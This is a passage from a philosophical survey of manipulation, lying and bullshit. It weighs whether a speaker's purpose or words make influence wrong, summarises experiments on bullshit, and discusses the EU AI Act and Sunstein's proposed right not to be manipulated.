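Another reply concerns rights. Warren Quinn held that people have a stronger right against intended harm than against harm that is merely foreseen. Frances Kamm denies that the pilot's victims have any right that he act only for good reasons, since his reasons make no difference to what happens to them. McMahan tests her argument with a case he calls Altruistic Killer. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could stop her only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you aren't obliged to. But you want the man's organs to go to patients who need them, and the enemy might damage them, so you shoot him in the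 head yourself. He is no worse off than if you had stood by, yet he seems to have had a right that you not kill him. If his rights can depend on whether you kill him or let him die, even when this makes no difference to him, McMahan sees no obvious reason why they couldn't depend on what you intend.

This shows that such rights are possible, but Quinn's right is a right against *harm*. The strategic adviser's client was not harmed, unless being used is itself a harm.

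Wołk objects that Scanlon is attacking an absolutist view on which permissibility depends solely on intention. McMahan describes a more modest traditional view, on which a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Few of its supporters have thought that a good intention could make a wrong act permissible. But the tyrant is a problem for the modest view too, because his bad motive doesn't make it wrong for him to spare the man.

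Both sides accept that intention can matter in special circumstances. McMahan's example is a person who has promised to act only with a certain intention. Professional advisers may have made roughly this kind of promise, if they have undertaken to base their recommendations on what is good for the client. An adviser who based his choice on the commission would then have broken his promise, even if the client's good would have led him to recommend the same fund. A stranger in a pub who praised the fund to get a referral fee would have broken no promise. This difference fits Greenspan's suggestion, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship. These cases don't show that a selfish purpose makes influence wrong in general.

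Thomson's argument is also compatible with lying being wrong. If the lying adviser asked whether he may say that the fund beat the market, we could sensibly answer, "Only if you believe it did." We could also sensibly ask the careless adviser whether he had checked. These replies depend on the speaker's state of mind, but they concern what he knows, not why he wants to speak. *Scanlon on Permissibility and Double Effect* (2012) says that Scanlon's later account makes permissibility depend on what a person should have known at the time. The paper objects that this neglects Scanlon's own emphasis on permissibility as a question for someone deciding what to do. The careless adviser's case fits both ideas, since he could look up the fund before he speaks.

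If Thomson and Scanlon are right, accounts based on a speaker's ulterior purpose explain blame and distrust better than they explain wrongness. The strategic adviser's client may reasonably say, "You would have lied to me if you had needed to," and take his money elsewhere, but he would have trouble naming anything the adviser should have said differently.

Experiments on people's reactions don't settle whether a speaker's purpose can make influence wrong. *That's BS!* (Cole, McIlwee and colleagues, 2020) reports vignette studies in which participants rated speakers' warmth, competence and morality. Liars and bullshitters with malicious intent got the lowest ratings, while the consequences had mixed effects. But participants were rating the speakers, and Thomson agrees that bad intentions make someone a worse person.

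### What makes manipulation wrong

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues in his 2025 book that manipulation is "not even typically bad", and that it seems bad because we think of extreme examples. He counts soothing someone's insecurities by nonrational means to make a conversation go more smoothly as manipulation, and he thinks human relations depend on a good deal of such manipulation. Even so, some manipulation is clearly wrong, and philosophers disagree about why.

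The most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it harms people. It can keep them in abusive relationships or draw them into exploitative contracts, and in politics it may weaken democratic institutions. This explanation favours neither the speaker's purpose nor his words, because it depends only on what happens to people. By this standard, the strategic adviser did nothing wrong. Neither did the paternalistic adviser, since the client gained, and for that reason few if any philosophers accept harm as the whole explanation, though it may still make a wrong worse.

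Many people say instead that manipulation undermines autonomy, roughly a person's ability to govern her own life. Sarah Buss challenged this in 2005, arguing that manipulators don't take away their victims' ability to choose, and usually rely on it. She also argued that an autonomous person wouldn't necessarily refuse to let others manipulate her. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate in ways we could fairly call manipulative. Someone who waits a day before answering a message, so as not to seem too keen, may be doing what the other person would want.

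Defenders of autonomy can answer that a false belief about how to reach your goals makes you less able to reach them, even if you still reason well and your values are your own. Othello decides for himself what to do about Desdemona, but he isn't in control of his life while Iago controls what he takes to be evidence. They can also say that manipulation in romance isn't wrong if an autonomous person would consent to it.

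On their first answer, the mistaken adviser reduces his client's autonomy as much as the lying adviser does, because he also gives the client a false belief about how to reach his goals. If only the lying adviser wrongs his client, the loss of autonomy can't fully explain the wrong. The explanation must also include what the adviser knew or intended.

Irving's invented story about Tonya's friends raises a different problem, because it helps her keep a decision she made autonomously. It still seems that he should have found an honest way to help, if there was one. A defender of autonomy could say that he undermined her autonomy that evening while protecting it in the long run. But some people think it is always wrong to undermine a person's autonomy, even to protect it later.

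A more Kantian explanation gives the speaker's purpose a larger role. Thomas Hill finds in Kant the idea that respecting others means reasoning with them and not manipulating them "by nonrational techniques". Mills's remark about causal levers suggests the same complaint, that a manipulator operates people as if they were devices. On this view the strategic adviser does seem to wrong his client, because he uses the fund's good record only to get the client to do what he wants.

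Thomson's argument is hardest to answer here, because if the adviser treats his client as a device by telling him the truth, it is unclear what he should have done instead. A Kantian might say that he should have been ready to mention the reasons against buying, if there had been any. But that concerns what he would do in other conversations, and he could fail to meet that standard without saying anything wrong in this one.

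Renzo's version avoids the problem. He thinks a manipulator treats someone as a mere means by turning her own judgment to the manipulator's purposes. But he also requires that the manipulator try to make her respond badly to her reasons, so the strategic adviser doesn't count as a manipulator. The speaker's purpose still matters for Renzo, but only if it includes this failure by the listener.

Baron's account of manipulativeness as a vice fits best with Thomson's view, because it lets us criticise the strategic adviser's character without finding fault with his remark. She contrasts it with the opposite vice, which includes withholding helpful advice and failing to stop a drunk guest from driving home. An adviser who kept quiet about the fund because he distrusted his own motives might have that opposite vice. But the vice of trying too hard to influence people covers more than manipulation.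 A man who keeps giving his sister excellent arguments for changing jobs after she has asked him to stop goes too far without manipulating her.

Noggle's 2025 book argues that manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes, which are bad. This explains why we might mind being manipulated even when we lose nothing by it. The encyclopedia entry mentions the worry that this account misses the sense of violation people often feel, and Cohen questions whether mistakes have the right kind of badness to explain why manipulation is wrong. The lying adviser's client feels that somebody has done something to him, while the mistaken adviser's client, who has made the same mistake and lost the same money, might just feel unlucky or annoyed.

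Noggle could reply that it is worse to do something bad to someone on purpose than by accident, just as it is worse to punch a person than to stumble into him. That is plausible, but then the sense of violation comes from the manipulator's intention, and the badness of the mistake alone can't explain it.

Sophie Gibert thinks the search for a distinctive wrong in manipulation is misguided. She argued in 2023 that when manipulating someone is wrong, it is only because it infringes some independent right of theirs. A swindler who manipulates a widow out of her savings, for example, wrongs her by taking money she hasn't validly agreed to give. On this view it doesn't matter much whether we put the fault in his purpose or in his words, because the wrong depends on which right he infringed and what that right protects her from.

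It is hard to find a right that is infringed in every case. Gibert needs a right that we have independent grounds to recognise, so she can't appeal to a right not to be manipulated, which Sunstein has proposed as a legal right. If the guilt-tripping mother infringes her grown-up daughter's right to run her own life, she would seem to infringe it equally by turning up every day with sensible arguments, yet the guilt trip seems wrong in a way that the arguments don't. The strategic adviser probably infringes no right, unless his client was entitled to disinterested advice. Renzo has published a critique of Gibert's view, and his own account implies that manipulation has a wrong of its own.

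### Whether bullshit is worse than lying

Frankfurt made a stronger moral claim about bullshit than most philosophers make about manipulation. He called it "a greater enemy of the truth" than lies are. *The Wrong of Bullshit* (2023) finds three reasons in his work for condemning it:

- A liar defies the authority of truth but still pays attention to it, while a bullshitter ignores it altogether.
- Someone who keeps ignoring the truth is likely to lose the habit of attending to how things are. A liar has to keep track of the facts, so lying needn't have this effect.
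- Civilised life and its institutions depend on respect for the difference between true and false, which indifference to truth wastes.

The second reason is a prediction about psychology, and Frankfurt gives no evidence for it. It also does not obviously apply to the careful advertisers he mentions, who may still check facts, such as train times, outside work.

*The Wrong of Bullshit* objects that some bullshit is justified. A father who thinks nobody can know whether there is an afterlife may still comfort his grieving daughter by describing where her dog has gone. An undercover agent may have to pose as an expert in a field she knows nothing about. Even if bullshit were worse than lying, that wouldn't make it always wrong, because lies are sometimes justified too.

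The paper proposes that bullshit is wrong when it is *negligent*. A roofer who throws debris into a busy street without looking is negligent, whether she is lazy, ignorant or hoping to hit somebody. Similarly, a speaker may be to blame for failing to take reasonable care over what he says, even if he never notices that he doesn't care. On this view, the fault is in the speaker's conduct, which explains what the careless adviser did wrong, whatever his reason for wanting to sell the fund. The view also allows the father to comfort his daughter.

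Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, rejects Frankfurt's ranking. He asks how far we can go on trusting someone we have caught, and distinguishes what a speaker asserts from what he implies. We normally assume that people assert only what they believe, that they don't assert what they disbelieve, and that they don't mislead us by what they imply. His results are as follows:

| Caught doing this | Trust that he asserts only what he believes | Trust that he doesn't assert what he disbelieves | Trust in what he implies |
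|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Asserting bullshit | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Misleading with true statements | Kept | Kept | Lost |

By this measure, lying does the most damage. Webber's example of a misleader is Michael Howard, a former British Home Secretary. The interviewer Jeremy Paxman asked him the same yes-or-no question twelve times in under two minutes. Howard talked around it each time and became an object of ridicule.

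 But Webber thinks that because Howard so persistently refused to lie, he may have given people more reason to trust what he does assert.

The middle row of the table depends on a narrow definition. Webber is interested in the bullshitter who neither believes nor disbelieves what he says, and counts anyone who asserts what he disbelieves as a liar. So the bullshitter hasn't yet said anything he thinks is false. But if we catch the careless adviser inventing a fund's record to earn a commission, it isn't obvious why we should trust him not to lie. Frankfurt's bullshitter will say whatever suits him, and if we discover that somebody is like this, we might reasonably stop trusting him altogether.

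Reitsma, writing in a 2025 symposium on Frankfurt in the journal *Zeal*, comes closer to Frankfurt's ranking, although he defines bullshitting as deceptive insinuation. When a liar denies having misled us, we can point to what he said. A bullshitter can truthfully answer, "I never actually said that," and we then have to show what he meant to suggest. Politicians can exploit this by producing more insinuations than anyone has time to expose. Reitsma adds that it generally makes sense to punish offences more severely when they are harder to detect, and concludes that bullshitters bear a deeper responsibility when we need the truth.

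Webber and Reitsma partly judge the same behaviour, since Howard's evasions are the kind of thing Reitsma calls bullshit. Webber treats it as less serious because a listener can still ask a direct question, while Reitsma treats it as more serious because the speaker leaves so much for the listener to do. Who is right seems to depend on whether the listener can ask. Paxman could, with a television audience to help him, but someone watching an advertisement for a weight-loss pill can't question the advertiser.

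Neither comparison fully answers Cova's charge that, on accounts like Frankfurt's, the fault lies with the producer of bullshit and not with the product. When the careless adviser happens to be right about the fund, his client gets a true and useful statement. Webber can say that the adviser has risked his credibility, and Reitsma can say that such people force everyone to be more wary. Both are good reasons to discourage the practice, but neither identifies a defect in the statement. Someone who thinks bullshit is wrong because of how it is made may see no need to find one.

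### Experiments on liars and bullshitters

Frankfurt's ranking is partly a claim about effects, and the psychologist John Petrocelli has tested one version of it. His "insidious bullshit hypothesis" is that people judge bullshit less harshly than lies and that it does more damage as a result. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, describes a 2023 study in which Petrocelli and his colleagues showed people an advertisement for an invented gluten-free pizza, then told them that the advertiser was either a known liar or a known bullshitter. Two weeks later, those told about a bullshitter liked the pizza more than those told about a liar. The researchers also found that people were more willing to dismiss a claim entirely if they thought it was a lie.

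Dolan reports that the bullshitter's influence grew over the two weeks. But the abstract of *Bullshit Can be More Persuasive Than Lies* (Petrocelli, Seta and Seta, 2022) reports a difference in both immediate and later attitudes. So part of the effect may be that people discount a bullshitter's claims less from the start.

Trusting a bullshitter more than a liar could be reasonable, because a liar says what he thinks is false, while a bullshitter may be right by luck. The first of three newer experiments by Petrocelli and colleagues, which Dolan also describes, has the same ambiguity. They asked 204 students to rate how likely 42 statements were to be true, on an 11-point scale. Half of the statements were true. The students gave the same statements higher ratings when they thought the speaker was a bullshitter rather than a liar, and higher ratings still when they thought the speaker was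 an average person. Their greater trust in the bullshitter than in the liar may also have been reasonable.

The second experiment, with 293 students, used the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before. The students first rated how interesting 66 statements were, and later rated the truth of 88 statements, some new and some repeated, on a six-point scale. The researchers told one group that the author had instructions to include some obvious lies, and another group that he had instructions to include statements with no regard for the truth. Some students got this warning before they read anything, and others only before the final ratings.

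An early warning weakened the illusory truth effect in every group. After a late warning, the control group and the students who had heard about lies corrected their ratings. Those who had heard about bullshit kept rating the repeated false statements as true, and the effect was stronger for them than in any other condition. This is better evidence for Petrocelli's hypothesis, because having seen a statement before is no reason to believe it.

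The warnings weren't quite equal, though, since a reader who expects *obvious* lies knows what to look for. In a third experiment, with 318 students, the researchers tried to remove such differences by telling one group that exactly half of the statements were false, another that half were lies, and another that half were bullshit. They found the same pattern. But bullshit can be true, so unless the instructions made clear that the bullshit was also false, students in that group could reasonably have expected fewer falsehoods than students told about lies.

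The claim that people judge bullshit less harshly than lying is also uncertain. Mtengwana (2025), in *Evaluating the social perceptions of bullshit versus lying*, found this difference in a study of 216 people but failed to replicate the result in another study of 190.

Petrocelli notes that his recent experiments measured only one effect of repetition, and that they relied on labels and didn't show anyone actually bullshitting. The labels matter for Frankfurt's claim because the students learned the author's purpose from them, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter hides his purpose, as a liar does. If a liar and a bullshitter say the same false thing and neither is found out, listeners have no reason to believe one more than the other. The experiments can therefore suggest why people might fail to correct their beliefs after they discover a bullshitter, but they can't show that his purpose did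 any harm before that.

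## Whether one definition can cover every case

Each definition of manipulation leaves out something that people call manipulation, or includes something they don't. Noggle's has trouble with the camping trip example, and Klenk's seems to count a passenger's scream as manipulation. Some philosophers respond by combining two definitions, and others give up on defining manipulation.

### Definitions with "or"

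Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone's behavior by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition originally included a third option, pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he dropped it because he decided that pressure is manipulative only if it targets a weakness that the manipulator thinks will stop the other person from resisting. A tenant who threatens to move out unless the landlord mends the boiler is applying pressure, but needn't be relying on any weakness in the landlord.

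The final version still doesn't state what its two halves have in common. Anyone could join two unrelated faults, such as deception and bad parking, and get a definition that sorts cases reliably without describing one kind of thing. According to the encyclopedia entry, there may be two kinds of manipulation, but we should accept this only after a serious search for something they share. G. A. Cohen accepted two kinds of bullshit, but that word already had two dictionary senses. By contrast, people who complain about guilt trips and people who complain about advertisements seem to mean the same thing by "manipulation".

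In Gorin's 2018 definition, which Shlomo Cohen quotes, the options do share an idea, since each is a way of failing to track someone's reasons. A manipulates B if A deliberately influences B to do something, without coercion, and one of these conditions holds:

1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but that reason isn't what motivates A.
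3. B's reason does motivate A, but A deliberately gets B to act for some other reason.
4. A uses a method that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as background music.

The strategic adviser meets the second condition. Cohen objects that an encouraging pat on a colleague's shoulder meets the fourth. He also thinks we must already understand manipulation to know which condition to apply. David has an ulterior motive in both versions of the party story, but Cohen thinks the motive matters only when David seeks Dina out. Gorin could answer that we don't need to choose a condition, because meeting any one is enough, so David manipulates Dina both times. Cohen and Gorin would then disagree about whether David manipulates Dina when she asks for advice, but not about whether the definition is clear.

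### A cluster of features

Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on nonrational impulses all count towards it, but we can't say exactly which combinations are enough. She called this "combinatorial vagueness", a term that Jongepier and Klenk trace to the philosopher William Alston. They point out that geologists study mountains even though the concept of a mountain has no exact boundary either.

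Two of Cohen's examples support Ackerman's claim. In one, Michael advises Rachel to take a master's degree until the job market improves. He gives this advice because it is excellent, and he plans to follow it himself. But Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he speaks in a flat voice to keep her from guessing his plans. In the other, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D, but Gabby doesn't mind whether she gets A or D. Daphne persuades her to choose B, then C, then D, giving sensible arguments at each step.

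Cohen thinks both Michael and Daphne are manipulative. Yet Michael wants nothing for himself and is trying to prevent a mistake, while in Daphne's case, Gabby never reasons badly and ends up with something she was happy to have. A definition based on concealment might cover both cases, but the mother who openly makes her daughter feel guilty would be a counterexample.

For Cohen, what unites the cases is a way of seeing them. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are usually too entangled to separate. As the details of an influence change, we reach a point where we start to see one person operating another like a machine. He calls this metaphor "mechanification". In his next chapter, Cohen lists ten features that make an influence more manipulative, none of them necessary. Nine of them fall roughly into three groups:

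- **The speaker:** what kind of intention he has, how intense it is, whether he acts for his own sake, and whether he makes the target a pawn in a grand plan.
- **The method:** whether it gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability, bypasses or subverts rational control, or lacks transparency.
- **The effect:** what the influence does to the target.

The tenth feature is that people hardly expect to be influenced in the situation. This may help explain why it matters to Cohen that David approached Dina, since people who ask for advice expect it to influence them.

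Cohen's list doesn't include whether what the speaker says is true. A false statement matters only indirectly, for example when it hides something or harms the listener. So he gives much more weight to what the speaker is doing than to the words the speaker uses, though he doesn't make any one feature decisive.

An influence with more of these features is closer to a typical case of manipulation. Many of them vary in degree, so counting them gives only a rough ranking, but the five advisers would probably come out in this order:

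1. The paternalistic adviser works on his client's fear of poverty, distorts his judgment and hides that he is doing so. He has nearly all the features of method, though he isn't acting for his own sake.
2. The lying adviser acts for his own gain, conceals the truth and costs his client money. But a plain lie doesn't require him to get into the client's head, as Cohen says of Smith's "No clue!"
3. The careless adviser also acts for gain and hides that he hasn't checked, but he isn't set on making the client believe something false.
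4. The strategic adviser acts for gain too, but he gives a good reason and his client does well. If the client knows about the commission, he isn't even hiding his motive.
5. The mistaken adviser has only the bad effect on his client, and few people would call him manipulative at all.

Small changes would change the order. The lying adviser might move to the top if he studied his client for weeks and tailored the lie to him. The strategic adviser would move up if he sought out a lonely client who was likely to mistake a sales call for friendship.

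The ranking seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the strategic adviser. Two people can agree about which features he has but disagree about whether he manipulates his client, because they disagree about whether acting for his own sake should count when his reason is good. The list simply includes that feature. Cohen accepts that people may reasonably disagree about particular cases, which is realistic but gives them no way to resolve this one.

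### A word that no longer accuses

Cohen begins his book with examples of what he counts as manipulation on an ordinary morning. You set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed. You tell your small daughter that she'll be truly grown up if she can dress faster than you, and on the stairs you manage a big smile for your grouchy landlord. None of these acts seems morally wrong.

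In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation isn't *pro tanto* wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also argues that it isn't inherently bad, because it helps people cooperate and understand one another when reasoning with them would fail or backfire. In *On Manipulation in Politics*, Cohen (2025) extends this to mobilising supporters and negotiating, and claims that some manipulation would remain even in a realistic political utopia.

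The first step is too quick. Everyone in a doctor's waiting room may be ill without all having the same disease, and similarly every case of manipulation might be wrong in some respect, but not always the same one. Jongepier and Klenk make the more careful claim that if manipulative acts have no necessary element in common, there can't be the *same* moral reason against all of them. To show that manipulation isn't always *pro tanto* wrong, Cohen needs a case that has none of the wrong-making features. The smile at the landlord might be one, but many people would deny that it is manipulation.

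The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a neutral definition may suit some scientific purposes but loses much of what people mean by "manipulation". We usually call an influence manipulative partly to criticise it, and "you manipulated me" would hardly be an accusation if smiling at a landlord counted as manipulation.

Cohen could answer that the accusation is about degree, just as "you're noisy" is a complaint even though everyone makes some noise. But louder noise is generally more annoying, whereas the ranking of the advisers doesn't match how badly they behave. The paternalistic adviser ranks above the lying adviser, although most people would think the liar had behaved worse. So on Cohen's view, even calling someone *very* manipulative leaves open how much we should blame him.

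### What a definition is for

Philosophers who doubt that one definition exists often doubt that we need one. Barnhill discusses the company Cambridge Analytica, which obtained data about at least 50 million Facebook users without their knowledge and purportedly used it to build personality profiles of American voters. She would rather ask which feature of the influence led people to complain, and whether an influence with that feature is a problem, than argue about whether political messages based on such profiles meet a definition of manipulation. People might object to the secret use of their data, for example, or to messages that play on their fears. She still finds definitions useful, because they suggest what might be wrong with an influence.

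Sophie Gibert also thinks we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. This fits her view that wrongful manipulation always infringes some independent right, because we could then look for the infringed right directly.

This approach works best if one of the features is objectionable in itself. It helps less if the objection is to a combination of features. When David approaches Dina, neither his ulterior aim nor his knowledge that she is attracted to him is obviously wrong by itself. Someone who thinks that David has wronged her needs to explain how the two combine, and that explanation would already supply much of an account of manipulation.

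Sunstein also doubts that a single definition can cover every case. He offers two in his 2025 book, and he intends the preferred definitions in its opening chapter to cover an important set of cases, but not all of them. That may be enough for a lawmaker, who can ban only some kinds of manipulation. But the lawmaker still has to decide whether the ban depends on what someone was trying to do.

### Objectives and effects in law

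The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mentions both purpose and effect. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The distortion must work by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

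The word "purposefully" seems to require an intention, but the phrase "or the effect" seems to make one unnecessary. The Act's preamble says that the company need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind the courts, interpret "purposefully" broadly, to include techniques that objectively aim to undermine people's free choice. On that reading, a system that learned such techniques in training could fall under the ban even if nobody intended it to learn them. This resembles Klenk's proposal to look at what a system is for when there is no motive to examine.

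A law could be about the aim, the effect, or a particular practice, and each choice has different consequences:

| What the law bans | What someone must prove | Accidental harm | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to distort a decision | What the person or company was aiming at | Not covered | Covered |
| Distorting a decision | That people would otherwise have decided differently | Covered | Not covered |
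| A listed practice, such as charging a hidden fee | That the company did it | Covered | Covered if the company used the practice |

In the earlier example, software kept a countdown clock because it made customers hurry. A ban on trying to distort decisions might fail there, because there may be no email in which anyone says the clock should mislead people. The clock's effect could be easier to prove, since the software's records may show how many more people bought something when they saw the clock. But those records wouldn't show which customers would have bought anyway, or that the others decided badly.

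A law based only on effects would also apply to the mistaken adviser, because his client wouldn't have bought the fund without his honest error. The AI Act avoids this by also requiring a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Because the Act requires significant harm, it probably wouldn't cover the countdown clock either if customers only hurried to buy a jumper.

The Act is less clear about failed attempts. The word "objective" suggests that trying is enough. But the text also requires that the system cause people to take a decision, although the resulting harm only has to be likely. Read literally, this requirement applies whether the distortion was an objective or only an effect, so a system designed to frighten people out of their savings might escape the ban if nobody believed it.

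Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, proposes a broad moral right and a much narrower legal one. He worries that a general legal ban would be vague and too broad, so he would start with the most egregious practices. He compares some of these to theft, because they take people's money or time without their consent. In the abstract of his earlier *Manipulation as Theft* (2022), he gives two moral grounds for the right. Kantians can object that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency, and people who care about welfare can object that it replaces a person's choice with that of an outsider, who probably knows less about what is good for her.

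In The Guardian's *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025), Sunstein says that in the worst cases, a company hasn't made clear to people that they are committing to certain terms, and they wouldn't agree to those terms if they were fully informed. Suppose a hotel advertises a room at $200 a night and adds $90 in fees it never mentioned. By this description, a guest who complains needn't show that anyone meant to trick her, and the hotel can't defend itself by saying that someone forgot to update the website.

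It may still be hard to prove what a hotel guest would have agreed to. Sunstein would prohibit billing people under terms they didn't actively accept unless it is *clear* that they would have accepted them, so the company would lose doubtful cases. A rule that simply requires hotels to display the full price would avoid this problem, and officials could enforce it before any guest had paid. But testing thousands of designs with software may turn up a trick that no such rule covers.

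Sunstein compares his proposal to the right to privacy, which two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, proposed in 1890 without being entirely clear about what it included. He thinks that protecting consumers and investors is urgent but that lawmakers should be more cautious about politics. One of his examples is a campaign advertisement that uses ugly photographs of an opponent, terrifying music, and accurate quotations taken out of context. To ban it, officials who might owe their jobs to one of the candidates would have to decide how frightening a campaign may be.
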